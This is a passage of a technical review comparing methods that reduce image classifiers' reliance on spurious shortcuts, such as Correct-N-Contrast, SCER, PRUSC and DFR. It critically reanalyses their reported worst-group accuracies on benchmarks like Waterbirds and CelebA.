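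The strength $B$ of the shortcut cancels out, although it matters greatly for logistic regression. With $\rho = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.15$, the core feature contributes 89 and the spurious one 4.4. With $\sigma = 0.6$, the core contribution falls to 5.6, and in Li and colleagues' simulations at that noise level the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and minority test points. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the spurious contribution grows without limit. So class-conditional models work only if a core feature predicts the label more consistently than the shortcut does. They should fail when the shortcut and label are completely correlated, which is where Yang and colleagues expect Chroma-VAE to do best.

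Earlier work on class-conditional models was discouraging. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) made such models robust to deliberately altered images on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021) reports high accuracy on CIFAR-10 but at most slight gains when the test distribution changed. Neither paper studied a known shortcut with labelled groups, so they are only weak evidence against Li and colleagues' findings. A more practical objection is that the diffusion classifier runs its network 200 times to classify each image in a two-class task, which Li and colleagues themselves call impractical.

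### Diffusion models as a source of unusual images

A diffusion model can also supply the images that disagreement methods need. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models on fully correlated data. Some of the generated images combined features in new ways, such as a shape in a colour it never had in training. They used 3,000 generated images as the unlabelled set and trained 100 networks to disagree on them, with five measures of disagreement.

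The table shows the share of networks that still relied mainly on the shortcut, with the range across the five measures. Without the disagreement term, every network relied mainly on the shortcut.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Real images without the correlation | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | colour | 84–99% | 89–96% |
| UTKFace | ethnicity | 62–94% | 77–98% |
| CelebA | pale skin | 86–100% | 91–100% |

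Scimeca and colleagues say the method is enough to remove dependence on shortcuts, but by these figures most networks still depended on them. Generated images were fairly close to real ones in effectiveness, but neither was very effective. Finding the few networks that had learned the intended feature would also require labels.

The usefulness of the generated images also depends on when the diffusion model's training stops. After too little training, its images don't resemble the data, and after too much, it reproduces the training correlation and generates few new combinations. The useful images come from a model that has not yet learned the training distribution accurately. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) treats the learned correlation as a fault to correct, but its real-world fairness tests use LSAC and Jigsaw,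 which are not image datasets.

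## Can training shape the representation itself around the core features?

Chroma-VAE has to model the whole image, so its features are only as good as its image model. Other methods leave out the reconstruction and train an ordinary feature extractor with class labels, adding the condition that images of one class should have similar features whatever their spurious attribute. If a waterbird in a forest had the same feature vector as one on a lake, no last layer could tell them apart. Imposing this condition requires knowing or guessing which images of a class differ in that attribute.

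### Correct-N-Contrast

Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, make this guess from an ERM network's predictions, much as JTT does. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network by ERM, with a strong penalty or early stopping so that it doesn't fit every image, and record its prediction for each training image.
2. Pick an image that this network classified correctly, called the anchor.
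3. Pick $M$ "positives", which have the anchor's class but a different prediction, and $N$ "negatives", which have another class but the anchor's prediction.
4. Train a new network to classify all these images, while moving the anchor's features towards those of the positives and away from those of the negatives.

If the anchor is a waterbird on a lake, the positives are waterbirds that the first network misclassified as landbirds, so most of them should be on land. The negatives are landbirds that it misclassified as waterbirds, so most of them should be on water. The anchor therefore shows the same type of bird as the positives, but usually has the same background as the negatives.

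Let $z$, $z_m^+$ and $z_n^-$ be the feature vectors of the anchor, the positives and the negatives, all scaled to length 1. The contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \frac{\exp(z \cdot z_m^+/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\exp(z \cdot z_j^+/\tau) + \sum_{n=1}^{N}\exp(z \cdot z_n^-/\tau)},$$

and training minimises $\lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} + (1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}}$ is the usual classification loss. The product $z \cdot z_m^+$ measures similarity, and a smaller $\tau$ makes differences in similarity count for more. For example, take one positive, one negative and $\tau = 0.5$. If the anchor's similarity is 0.2 to the positive and 0.8 to the negative, the loss is 1.46. With the similarities reversed, it is 0.26.

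The worst-group and average test accuracies, in per cent, were as follows:

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.6 | 97.3 | 47.7 | 94.9 |
| JTT | 83.8 | 89.3 | 81.5 | 88.1 |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 88.5 | 90.9 | 88.8 | 89.9 |
| Group DRO, with training group labels | 89.9 | 92.0 | 88.9 | 93.9 |

The first network's predictions matched the background in 94.7% of Waterbirds images and gender in 84.0% of CelebA images, so the method works even when a fair number of predictions don't match these attributes. It still uses group labels on the validation set for tuning.

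The choice of pairs matters more than the contrastive loss itself. When Zhang and colleagues chose positives and negatives by class alone, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.3%, no better than ERM. Most negative pairs then differ in both bird and background, so the network can separate them by background. Ignoring the class also failed when they tested an older method, which trains the features until a second network can't predict from them which of two sets an image comes from. With the sets defined by the ERM predictions, as a stand-in for the spurious attribute, worst-group accuracy was 37.4% on Waterbirds and 28.1% on CelebA, both below ERM. This method pushes the features toward unconditional independence from the spurious attribute, which a perfect bird classifier violates when waterbirds are more common on water.

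Part of the gain may come from reweighting. The positives and negatives are largely the images that JTT would repeat, and they also enter the classification loss, which gives minority images extra weight in that loss. On a five-colour version of ColoredMNIST with 99.5% correlation, worst-group accuracy was already 70.4% with $\lambda = 0.2$, compared with 77.4% with $\lambda = 0.8$, 74.5% for JTT and 0% for ERM.

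Another experiment gives better evidence that the features themselves changed. The researchers trained the extractor with only the contrastive loss, froze it, and then fitted the last layer with the ordinary classification loss, reaching 84.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. When they left the extractor unfrozen in the second stage, the skewed data undid the contrastive training, and the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was about as large as with ERM.

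### Does closeness guarantee accuracy?

Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound. For class $y$, let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(y)$ be the average distance between the feature vectors of two groups in that class, taking the largest value if there are several pairs of groups. Suppose the last layer's weight matrix has norm at most $B$, and the loss never exceeds $C_2$ and changes by at most $C_1$ per unit of change in the network's output. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

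$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{worst}}(y) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}}(y) \;\le\; B\,C_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(y) + \max_g\, C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\log(G_y/\delta)}{n_g}},$$

where $G_y$ is the number of groups in the class and $n_g$ the number of training images in group $g$.

The bound supports the idea but is weak on Waterbirds. With 56 waterbirds on land and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is $0.73\,C_2$, so even with perfectly aligned features, the bound allows a gap of 73% of the largest possible loss. For the 1,387 blond men in CelebA, the figure is 15%. The proof also assumes the network was fixed before the training images were drawn, but a network trained on those 56 images can learn to align their features without aligning the features of new images.

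Features can still contain the shortcut when the distance is small. When the researchers minimised the distance directly instead of using the contrastive loss, it fell to about a third on Waterbirds, but the features contained more information about the background. Worst-group accuracy hardly changed (88.9%), while average accuracy dropped from 90.9% to 82.3%. Bringing all images closer together reduces the distance without separating bird from background, and only the negatives in the contrastive loss counteract this.

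### Penalising a direction in feature space

If every training image has a group label, there is no need to guess the pairs. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (SCER) uses the labels to compute the average feature vector $\mu^{(y,d)}$ of each group, where $y$ is the class and $d$ the spurious attribute. From these averages it derives two directions. The spurious direction $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ is the difference between backgrounds within a class, averaged over classes. The core direction $\Delta_{\text{core}}$ is the difference between classes on the same background, averaged over backgrounds. For a last layer with weights $\beta$, training minimises

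$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{group DRO}} + \lambda_{\text{spur}} \frac{\beta \cdot \Delta_{\text{spur}}}{\lVert\beta\rVert_\Sigma} - \lambda_{\text{core}} \frac{\beta \cdot \Delta_{\text{core}}}{\lVert\beta\rVert_\Sigma}.$$

Here $\lVert\beta\rVert_\Sigma = \sqrt{\beta^\top \Sigma \beta}$ is the standard deviation of the classifier's score, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. The first fraction, $s$, is therefore the number of standard deviations the score moves when the background changes, and the second, $c$, is the same for a change of bird. The gradient reaches both the last layer and the extractor, so training can lower $s$ by changing either.

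The theory behind the penalty assumes that the features of each group follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, that a change of background shifts them equally in both classes, and that bird and background are almost completely correlated in training. The decision threshold then lies halfway between waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The average waterbird on water scores $(c+s)/2$ above the threshold. Moving it to land takes away $s$ and leaves $(c-s)/2$, so the error rate in the minority groups is

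$$E_{\text{worst}} = \Phi\left(\frac{s-c}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $c = 4$, the error rate is 2.3% for $s = 0$, 15.9% for $s = 2$ and 84.1% for $s = 6$.

This formula shows why relying on the background is harmful, but not why the features have to change. It holds for a linear classifier on any features that meet the assumptions, and DFR can also lower $s$ by refitting only $\beta$.

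The penalty in the main text also differs from the theory. It uses the absolute value of each feature's difference in means. If water raises one feature by 1 and lowers another by 1, and the classifier gives them weights of +1 and −1, the score moves by 2 but the penalty is zero. The formula also averages over the classes' weight vectors, so both terms cancel when two classes have opposite weights. The theorem therefore motivates the method more than it explains the results.

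SCER reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA. In the same comparison, group DRO reached only 78.6% on Waterbirds, but this gap exaggerates SCER's benefit. In a second comparison, which used early stopping for group DRO, SCER reached 91.7% and group DRO 90.7%.

The method requires group labels on the training and validation images, but the training labels can be inferred. On ColoredMNIST, the researchers inferred them with EIIL, then applied SCER or group DRO. When about 70% of the inferred labels were correct, average accuracy was 65.1% with SCER and 54.6% with group DRO. When more than 95% were correct, it was 72.6% and 68.2%, a gap no larger than the spread between runs.

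### Pruning a trained network

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, use no group labels at all, even for validation. They are the team that tested DFR on skin lesions. Their method, PRUSC, starts from a finished ERM network and assumes that images with the same spurious attribute form clusters in its feature space. When they divided the CelebA training images into eight clusters, 97.3% of the images had the most common gender of their cluster. The method then works as follows:

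1. Cluster the feature vectors of the training images. If at least 90% of a cluster belongs to one class, treat its remaining images as likely exceptions to the shortcut.
2. Build a subset of about 10% of the training data with equal numbers from each class. Include all the likely exceptions and fill up the rest evenly from the clusters.
3. Freeze the network's weights and learn which of them to keep. The loss combines classification, a penalty on the number of weights kept, and a contrastive loss. Positives have the anchor's class but come from another cluster, while negatives come from the anchor's own cluster, whatever their class.
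4. Set the other weights to zero, about half of them, and train the remaining network briefly on the subset with the classification loss alone.

The most informative comparison is with a new last layer fitted to the same subset, because both methods then use the same information about the shortcut. The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | ERM | New last layer, same subset | PRUSC | DFR, with group labels |
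|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 75.5 | 82.5 | 91.5 |
| CelebA | 49.7 | 67.7 | 89.7 | 88.3 |
| Skin lesions | 34.4 | 48.8 | 75.1 | 77.7 |

No training photograph of a malignant lesion has a coloured patch, so PRUSC was trained without examples of that group, whereas DFR was given artificial ones. Class balance alone can't explain PRUSC's result on the lesions, because the new last layer, fitted to the same balanced subset, reached only 48.8%.

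On CelebA, PRUSC's advantage over training a new last layer depended on the network. The gap was 22 points with ResNet-50 but 10 points with the smaller ResNet-18, where PRUSC reached 89.6% and a new last layer 79.5%. Retraining all the layers on the subset without pruning gave 78.9%. Pruning without the contrastive loss gave 41.8%, and omitting the final training gave 43.7%, so the gain came from combining the steps.

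Le and colleagues also found that worst-group accuracy on CelebA was unstable with fewer than eight clusters and varied with the share of weights removed. Measuring these effects on a new dataset would require group labels. The method would fail if the clusters followed another attribute, such as pose.

### Swapping features between images

A method can also construct the missing combinations in feature space. In *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) argue that giving extra weight to a few minority images isn't enough, because a network can memorise them. On a version of ColoredMNIST with ten digits and ten colours, they found that training on a wider variety of minority images helped more than repeating the same ones often. Accuracy on test images without the correlation was 67.2% when minority images made up 1% of the training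 data but half of every batch, and 78.0% when they made up 5% of the data but only 1% of every batch.

One method trains a network with two encoders, one meant for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Each encoder has its own linear classifier. Both classifiers receive both feature vectors, $z = [z_{\text{core}}; z_{\text{short}}]$, but each classifier's loss updates only its own encoder. To tell the two features apart, the method assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn. It uses the losses and image weights of Learning from Failure, with the shortcut branch as the biased network.

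After 10,000 training steps, the method starts shuffling the shortcut vectors within each batch. The core vector of a waterbird on water may then be paired with the shortcut vector of a landbird on land, and the combination imitates an image of a waterbird on land. The core classifier must predict the class of the image that $z_{\text{core}}$ came from, and the shortcut classifier must predict the class of the image that $z_{\text{short}}$ came from. Since most core vectors come from majority images, the artificial examples are far more varied than the real minority images.

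The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first two datasets have test images without the correlation. Corrupted CIFAR-10 links each class to a type of image distortion. In the face dataset, age is the label, gender is the spurious attribute, and every test image breaks the correlation.

| Dataset | Minority images in training | ERM | Learning from Failure | Feature swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
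| ColoredMNIST, ten classes | 1% | 52.1 | 61.9 | 81.7 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 25.8 | 33.1 | 36.5 |
| Faces | 0.5% | 56.9 | 62.2 | 63.9 |

On ColoredMNIST, swapping from the start, when the two vectors still mixed digit and colour, lowered the two-branch network's accuracy from 74.0% to 72.3%. It raised accuracy from 27.7% to 32.8% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and from 59.4% to 61.3% on the faces, though the gain on the faces is within the spread between runs. Delaying the swap gave the best result on all three datasets. However, swapping does not remove a shortcut that remains in $z_{\text{core}}$. The researchers describe the separation as good on all three datasets, but while the shortcut branch classified colour correctly for 98% of the digits, it classified gender correctly for only 49% of the faces, which is chance level. This may be why the gain over Learning from Failure was under two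 points on the faces.

### Where changed features beat reweighted ones

Izmailov and colleagues found that ERM features were as good as group DRO features after the last layer of each network was retrained. Constraining the features directly also hardly helps on the standard benchmarks when group labels are available. In the SCER comparison, DFR reached 91.0% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA, within a point of SCER. Correct-N-Contrast, using true attribute labels instead of ERM predictions, reached 90.1% and 89.2% on the same benchmarks, compared with 89.9% and 88.9% for group DRO. Weighting ordinary features better apparently provides most of the available gain.

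SCER's advantage is larger when minority images are very scarce. On ColoredMNIST, its lead over group DRO was half a point when 80% of the images followed the correlation and about two points when 95% did. At 99%, where the smallest group had 138 images, SCER reached 56.0%, compared with 38.7% for group DRO. The next-best method reached 47.5%, but with a standard deviation of 8.9 points.

SCER also did better than group DRO when one minority group was missing, scoring 59.6% against 44.1%. The second class still had 3,000 images in the unusual colour. Group DRO can't give weight to an empty group, but SCER's penalty on the direction of colour, learned from the second class, can presumably carry over to the first. This would work only if colour shifts the features of both classes in the same way, as the theory assumes.

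Both comparisons include only methods that scored above 70% at the 80% correlation. DFR scored 67.3% and was excluded, so neither result shows that it would have failed. A direct test would be to fit one new last layer to the SCER features and another to the ERM features, using the same balanced images for both.

PRUSC comes closer to such a test, and its results on CelebA and the skin lesions are the best evidence for changing the features when nobody has labelled the groups. An inferred subset still contains some of the correlation, so a new last layer fitted to it can still use the shortcut. A new last layer also can't repair a feature that mixes lesion and patch, whereas pruning can remove the connections through which the patch affects that feature.

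All four methods still depend on some images that break the correlation, though one minority group can be missing. If every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird on land, an ERM network's mistakes are only unusual majority images, so Correct-N-Contrast has no useful positives. SCER cannot compute the spurious direction, because each class appears on only one background. PRUSC can only bring together images that share both class and background. In the swapping method, the core branch has no minority images from which to learn that the background is the wrong cue.

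## How do the methods compare under the same test conditions?

ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 60.0% in the paper that introduced group DRO, 72.6% in the JTT paper and 74.9% in the DFR paper, although all three use the same dataset and architecture, a ResNet-50. JTT's 86.7% is therefore 14.1 points above the ERM baseline in its own paper, but 26.7 points above the one in the group DRO paper. A ranking compiled from separate papers would partly reflect differences in training settings.

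Two of those settings are the weight penalty and the stopping time. Sagawa and colleagues got their 60.0% with a weak penalty and 300 passes through the data. Their ERM network scored 21.3% with a strong penalty and 6.7% after a single pass, so these choices can move the baseline by more than 50 points. The tuning criterion also matters. Liu and colleagues chose their ERM baseline's settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which favours settings that suit the minority groups. Kirichenko and colleagues added random crops and flips. Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% with a better-tuned ERM. The papers differ in several settings at once, so their figures don't show how many points each setting contributes.

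Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, measured the effect of the stopping rule separately. (They are not the team behind Chroma-VAE.) They trained many methods on 12 datasets and recorded validation results throughout each run. They compared the network each rule would keep with the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. The table gives the average loss of worst-group accuracy in percentage points.

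| Keep the network with | Waterbirds | CelebA | Mean of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on the worst class | 0.8 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Highest average of the class accuracies | 1.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 7.2 | 18.6 | 10.2 |
| Lowest loss | 12.5 | 18.1 | 9.8 |

On Waterbirds, stopping training at the lowest loss lowers accuracy by about as much as the ERM baselines differ between the group DRO and JTT papers. Using worst-class accuracy to decide when to stop needs no group labels and works best overall. It loses more accuracy on CelebA, whose validation images are skewed, than on Waterbirds, whose validation images are balanced.

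### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

*Change is Hard* tested 20 methods under one protocol on nine image datasets and three text datasets. For each method on each dataset, it tried 16 random combinations of settings, then ran the best combination three times with different random seeds.

In their main comparison, Yang and colleagues provided no group labels, even for validation. Methods that need groups used the classes instead, and Yang and colleagues chose the settings by worst-class accuracy. In another comparison, they provided all the group labels but chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on the test set, so those figures are optimistic. The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent. Classifier retraining fits a new last layer while sampling each class equally often.

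| Method | Waterbirds, with group labels | Waterbirds, without | CelebA, with group labels | CelebA, without | Mean of 12 datasets, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 69.1 | 62.6 | 57.6 | 59.9 |
| Learning from Failure | 75.2 | 75.0 | 53.0 | 53.0 | 52.9 |
| CVaR DRO | 75.5 | 75.5 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 57.8 |
| JTT | 72.0 | 71.2 | 70.0 | 48.3 | 60.1 |
| Reweighting | 86.9 | 71.9 | 89.7 | 69.6 | 63.6 |
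| Group DRO | 78.6 | 73.1 | 89.0 | 68.3 | 64.5 |
| Classifier retraining | 79.7 | 76.3 | 87.2 | 69.6 | 66.1 |
| DFR | 91.0 | 89.0 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 66.2 |

Without group labels, the two methods that replace only the last layer perform best. JTT matches ERM on average but does worse on CelebA, and Learning from Failure does much worse than ERM. JTT and Learning from Failure both did much better in the JTT paper, which used validation group labels for tuning.

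DFR's 89.0% on Waterbirds without group labels is less impressive than it looks. According to the paper, DFR refits the last layer on validation images, and balancing the classes in those images gives most of the benefit of group labels on Waterbirds, as it does for Evidential Alignment. This probably explains why DFR beats classifier retraining by 12.7 points on Waterbirds but by only 4.1 on CelebA.

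The mean over all datasets is a doubtful measure of resistance to shortcuts. DFR gains 34.1 points on CheXpert, which accounts for almost half of its total lead over ERM. But CheXpert's recorded attributes are nearly unrelated to the label, and its classes are very unequal in size, so methods that balance the classes do well on it whether or not they remove a shortcut.

Group DRO's 78.6% on Waterbirds is also far below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues published. The hyperparameter search covered the learning rate, the batch size and the step size for the group weights, but apparently not the weight penalty, on which group DRO depends heavily. The SCER comparison has the same 78.6% for group DRO and the same 91.0% and 90.4% for DFR, so these figures presumably come from this benchmark and reflect the same selection on test data.

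Yang and colleagues also sorted the datasets by their main difficulty and balanced the training of either the feature extractor or the last layer. Balancing the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets with spurious correlations and by 11.9 points on those with classes of unequal size. It made no difference when some attribute values were rare, and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points when the test images had attribute values absent from training. Balancing the extractor raised accuracy by 1.1 points when attribute values were rare, but did not raise it on the other datasets. Yang and colleagues conclude from this that ERM features are not always good enough, but a gain of 1.1 points is weak support.

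Higher worst-group accuracy can also hide a drop in precision. With group labels, DFR's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 27.8 points higher than ERM's, but its precision on the worse class was 63.2%, compared with 76.4% for ERM. Given the method's other scores, that class must be "blond", so more than a third of the people whom DFR labels blond are not. On Waterbirds, the same measure rose from 60.7% to 77.5%, which conflicts with the paper's claim that the trade-off is fundamental. The drop on CelebA more likely comes from balancing the classes, which makes a network predict the rare class more often.

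### Eight exceptions per group

The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, from April 2026, tests a much harder case. The follicle dataset keeps its original 1,507 images, but each of the others has only 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, 98% of each class follows the correlation, which leaves eight training images and two validation images in each minority group. In the asymmetric version, one class has the shortcut in half of its images and the other in 2%, so there is only one minority group. All networks are ResNet-18s trained from random weights.

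The comparison includes group DRO, DFR, the counterfactual method CFKD and two methods that work with a direction in feature space. To find this direction, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC take images of one class. If $a$ is the feature vector at some layer and $q$ is 1 for images with the shortcut and 0 for the others, the direction is

$$v = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(a, q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q)},$$

which is simply the mean feature vector with the shortcut minus the mean without it. P-ClArC then scales $v$ to length 1 and replaces each feature vector by

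$$a' = (I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top \bar{a}_0,$$

where $\bar{a}_0$ is the mean for images without the shortcut. Every image then has the same value along $v$, so later layers cannot use that direction. RR-ClArC leaves the features in place and adds a penalty, in its basic form $\lambda(\nabla_a f(a) \cdot v)^2$, on how much the output $f$ changes when the features move along $v$. Both methods lose information about the class if the core feature partly lies along $v$, and in the symmetric datasets one of the two means rests on eight images.

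Except for CFKD, every method had the true group labels, and average group accuracy on the validation set decided between settings. CFKD used the share of its generated images in which, according to its teacher, the class really had changed. The worst-group test accuracies in per cent were as follows, with means calculated from the published figures:

| Dataset | Original | CFKD | RR-ClArC | Group DRO | P-ClArC | DFR |
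|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 50.3 | 37.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 58.8 | 63.0 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 42.7 | 14.3 | 1.5 |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 43.0 | 55.8 | 41.8 |
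| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 75.6 | 65.3 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| Mean worst-group accuracy | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 48.4 | 47.9 | 35.8 |
| Mean average group accuracy | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 68.8 |

CFKD ranks first in the study because it has the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets. It has the highest worst-group accuracy on four, and its mean worst-group accuracy is only 2.9 points above RR-ClArC's. On the asymmetric Camelyon17 images, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy, and the researchers could not find out why because judging generated tissue images requires a specialist.

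DFR ranked first in *Change is Hard* but last here. The researchers refitted its last layer on images that the network had already trained on, 32 of them for most datasets. The network usually classified all 32 correctly before the refitting, which could therefore hardly reduce the loss. On the follicles, DFR had 93 images per group, of which the network classified 81.6% correctly, and it achieved the best worst-group accuracy of all the methods. Group DRO had a similar disadvantage, because it started from the finished ERM network instead of training its own. CFKD, by contrast, had a teacher that had trained on data without the correlation.

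The study is not an independent check on CFKD either. Both its authors also worked on the 2025 paper by Bender and colleagues, and the two papers report identical average group accuracies for CFKD and group DRO on the datasets they share. The DFR figures differ, with 63.2% on the symmetric Camelyon17 images in this study and 71.9% in the 2025 paper, although the original classifier has the same accuracy in both.

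Model selection adds a lot of noise. When a minority group has only two validation images, one more mistake on them lowers the average group accuracy by 12.5 points. On the asymmetric blond-hair data, P-ClArC did best on the validation images with a projection after layer 1, but test accuracy was highest with a projection after layer 6. The problem is worse for methods with many settings, because a large search is more likely to find a network that gets those two images right by luck.

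The researchers repeated the comparison with group labels from SpRAy, for which a person has to decide which clusters of heatmaps stand for the shortcut. This produced usable labels for five of the nine datasets. (The text lists the symmetric smiling data among the failures, but the tables show that it was the asymmetric version.) On those five, the mean worst-group accuracies in per cent, again calculated from the published figures, were:

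| Group labels | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 44.0 | 51.2 | 52.0 | 57.8 |
| From heatmaps | 38.6 | 48.7 | 41.1 | 48.4 |

CFKD, which uses no group labels, averages 64.1% on the same datasets. SpRAy's heatmap-based labels were nearly perfect for the squares but poor where the shortcut was subtle. In the symmetric smiling data, only 20% of the 30 images that SpRAy put into one minority group belonged there. For blond hair, with gender as the shortcut, SpRAy found no usable groups.

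RR-ClArC's results on the symmetric squares indicate how much the scores vary by chance. Its worst-group accuracy was 53.6% with the true labels and 75.2% with the heatmap labels, although the two sets of labels differ for only about three images in 1,000. Most differences between neighbouring methods in the large table are smaller than this 21.6-point gap.

### What the standard datasets leave out

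Waterbirds has an unusually strong correlation between attribute and label. Yang and colleagues measured this correlation by mutual information, scaled so that 1 means complete correlation. Waterbirds has a value of 0.67, and none of the other nine datasets with recorded attributes exceeds 0.13. A method that succeeds on Waterbirds has overcome a far stronger correlation than most real collections contain, but only a single one that somebody had already identified.

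Real images may contain several shortcuts. Suppose that the Waterbirds photographs also carried a photographer's mark that matched the class in 95% of images, independently of the background. There would be eight groups instead of four, and only about three of the 1,113 waterbirds would break both correlations, so a subset with equal groups would have about 24 images. If only the original four groups were balanced, the mark would still match the class in 95% of images. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes a dataset for this case, UrbanCars. In one version the spurious attribute is the background, in another it is an object next to the car, and a third has several spurious attributes at once.

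Their study examines how training on a small part of the data affects robustness. It also tests an assumption behind JTT and similar methods, that difficult images tend to be minority images. They ranked images by difficulty and measured average precision, which is high if minority images come first and roughly equals their share of the data if the ranking is random. One measure of difficulty was how often the network learned an image and then forgot it. Ranking by this measure gave an average precision of 23.9% on Waterbirds, against 4.7% for a random order, and 35.9% on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs, against 30.4%. Two other measures, based on the network's error and its uncertainty, did clearly better than chance on all five datasets in this test.

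Distance from the class centre in feature space was much worse for finding minority images. On the UrbanCars version with the extra object, its average precision was 5.2%, compared with 5.0% for a random order. Methods that look for minority images by their position in feature space may therefore work on simple datasets and fail on more realistic ones.

Unknown shortcuts are harder to test for, because worst-group accuracy can be computed only for groups someone has defined. The reproducibility study found two by accident. In the symmetric Camelyon17 data, a few images of healthy tissue had a black bar across them, and SpRAy grouped the images by the bar instead of by hospital. In the blond-hair data, it often grouped images by background colour. Neither attribute is labelled, so a classifier could rely on either one without affecting the published scores.

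Another weakness is that Waterbirds overlaps with ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes include dozens of bird species. Kirichenko and colleagues compared different training histories and showed that a network gets most of its information about birds from ImageNet. High scores on Waterbirds may therefore not carry over to tasks such as reading tissue images, where pretraining helps less. The reproducibility study avoids this overlap by using no pretrained weights.

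### Do large pretrained networks rely less on shortcuts?

Yang and colleagues repeated part of their benchmark with networks already trained on up to 3.6 billion images. They used ResNet-50 and ViT-B, a vision transformer that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. The training methods included DINO, which needs no labels, CLIP, which matches pictures with their captions, and SWAG, which uses hashtags on Instagram photographs as labels. The table gives worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, in per cent, with group labels available.

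| Network | Pretraining | Images in pretraining | ERM | JTT | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 1.2 million | 76.5 | 74.3 | 90.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Larger ImageNet, labels | 14 million | 74.5 | 75.9 | 90.2 |
| ResNet-50 | DINO | 1.2 million | 72.9 | 72.5 | 89.1 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 1.2 million | 51.2 | 52.6 | 80.4 |
| ViT-B | DINO | 1.2 million | 63.9 | 64.6 | 90.2 |
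| ViT-B | Larger ImageNet, labels | 14 million | 69.9 | 73.8 | 87.2 |
| ViT-B | CLIP, OpenAI's data | 400 million | 40.4 | 40.4 | 78.2 |
| ViT-B | CLIP, LAION data | 2.3 billion | 39.6 | 46.9 | 75.5 |
| ViT-B | SWAG | 3.6 billion | 82.7 | 81.2 | 87.5 |

The paper concludes that larger and more varied pretraining data improve worst-group accuracy. This holds for the vision transformers pretrained on labels or hashtags, whose scores rise from 51.2% to 82.7%, but not for ResNet-50. The two CLIP networks have the lowest ERM scores in the table despite their enormous pretraining datasets. The type of pretraining therefore seems to matter at least as much as the number of images, although the researchers' fine-tuning method on Waterbirds may also have suited the CLIP networks badly. Part of SWAG's gain could also come from being better at recognizing birds. On CheXpert X-rays, SWAG with ERM scored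 48.7%, below the 59.2% of the ResNet-50 pretrained with ordinary ImageNet labels.

JTT barely improves any of these networks on Waterbirds and sometimes lowers their scores. DFR improves all of them, by between 4.8 and 37.8 points, and narrows the gap between the best and worst networks from 43 points to 15. The networks therefore differ more in how much they rely on the background than in what information their features contain about the bird. Even with pretraining on billions of images, the correction was still needed.

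DFR can also score below ERM. On NICO++, which combines 60 classes with six kinds of surroundings, it did so with eight of the 11 pretrained networks, and it scored 0% with one of them. Some combinations of class and surroundings have no training images, and the validation set has only about 25 images per combination.

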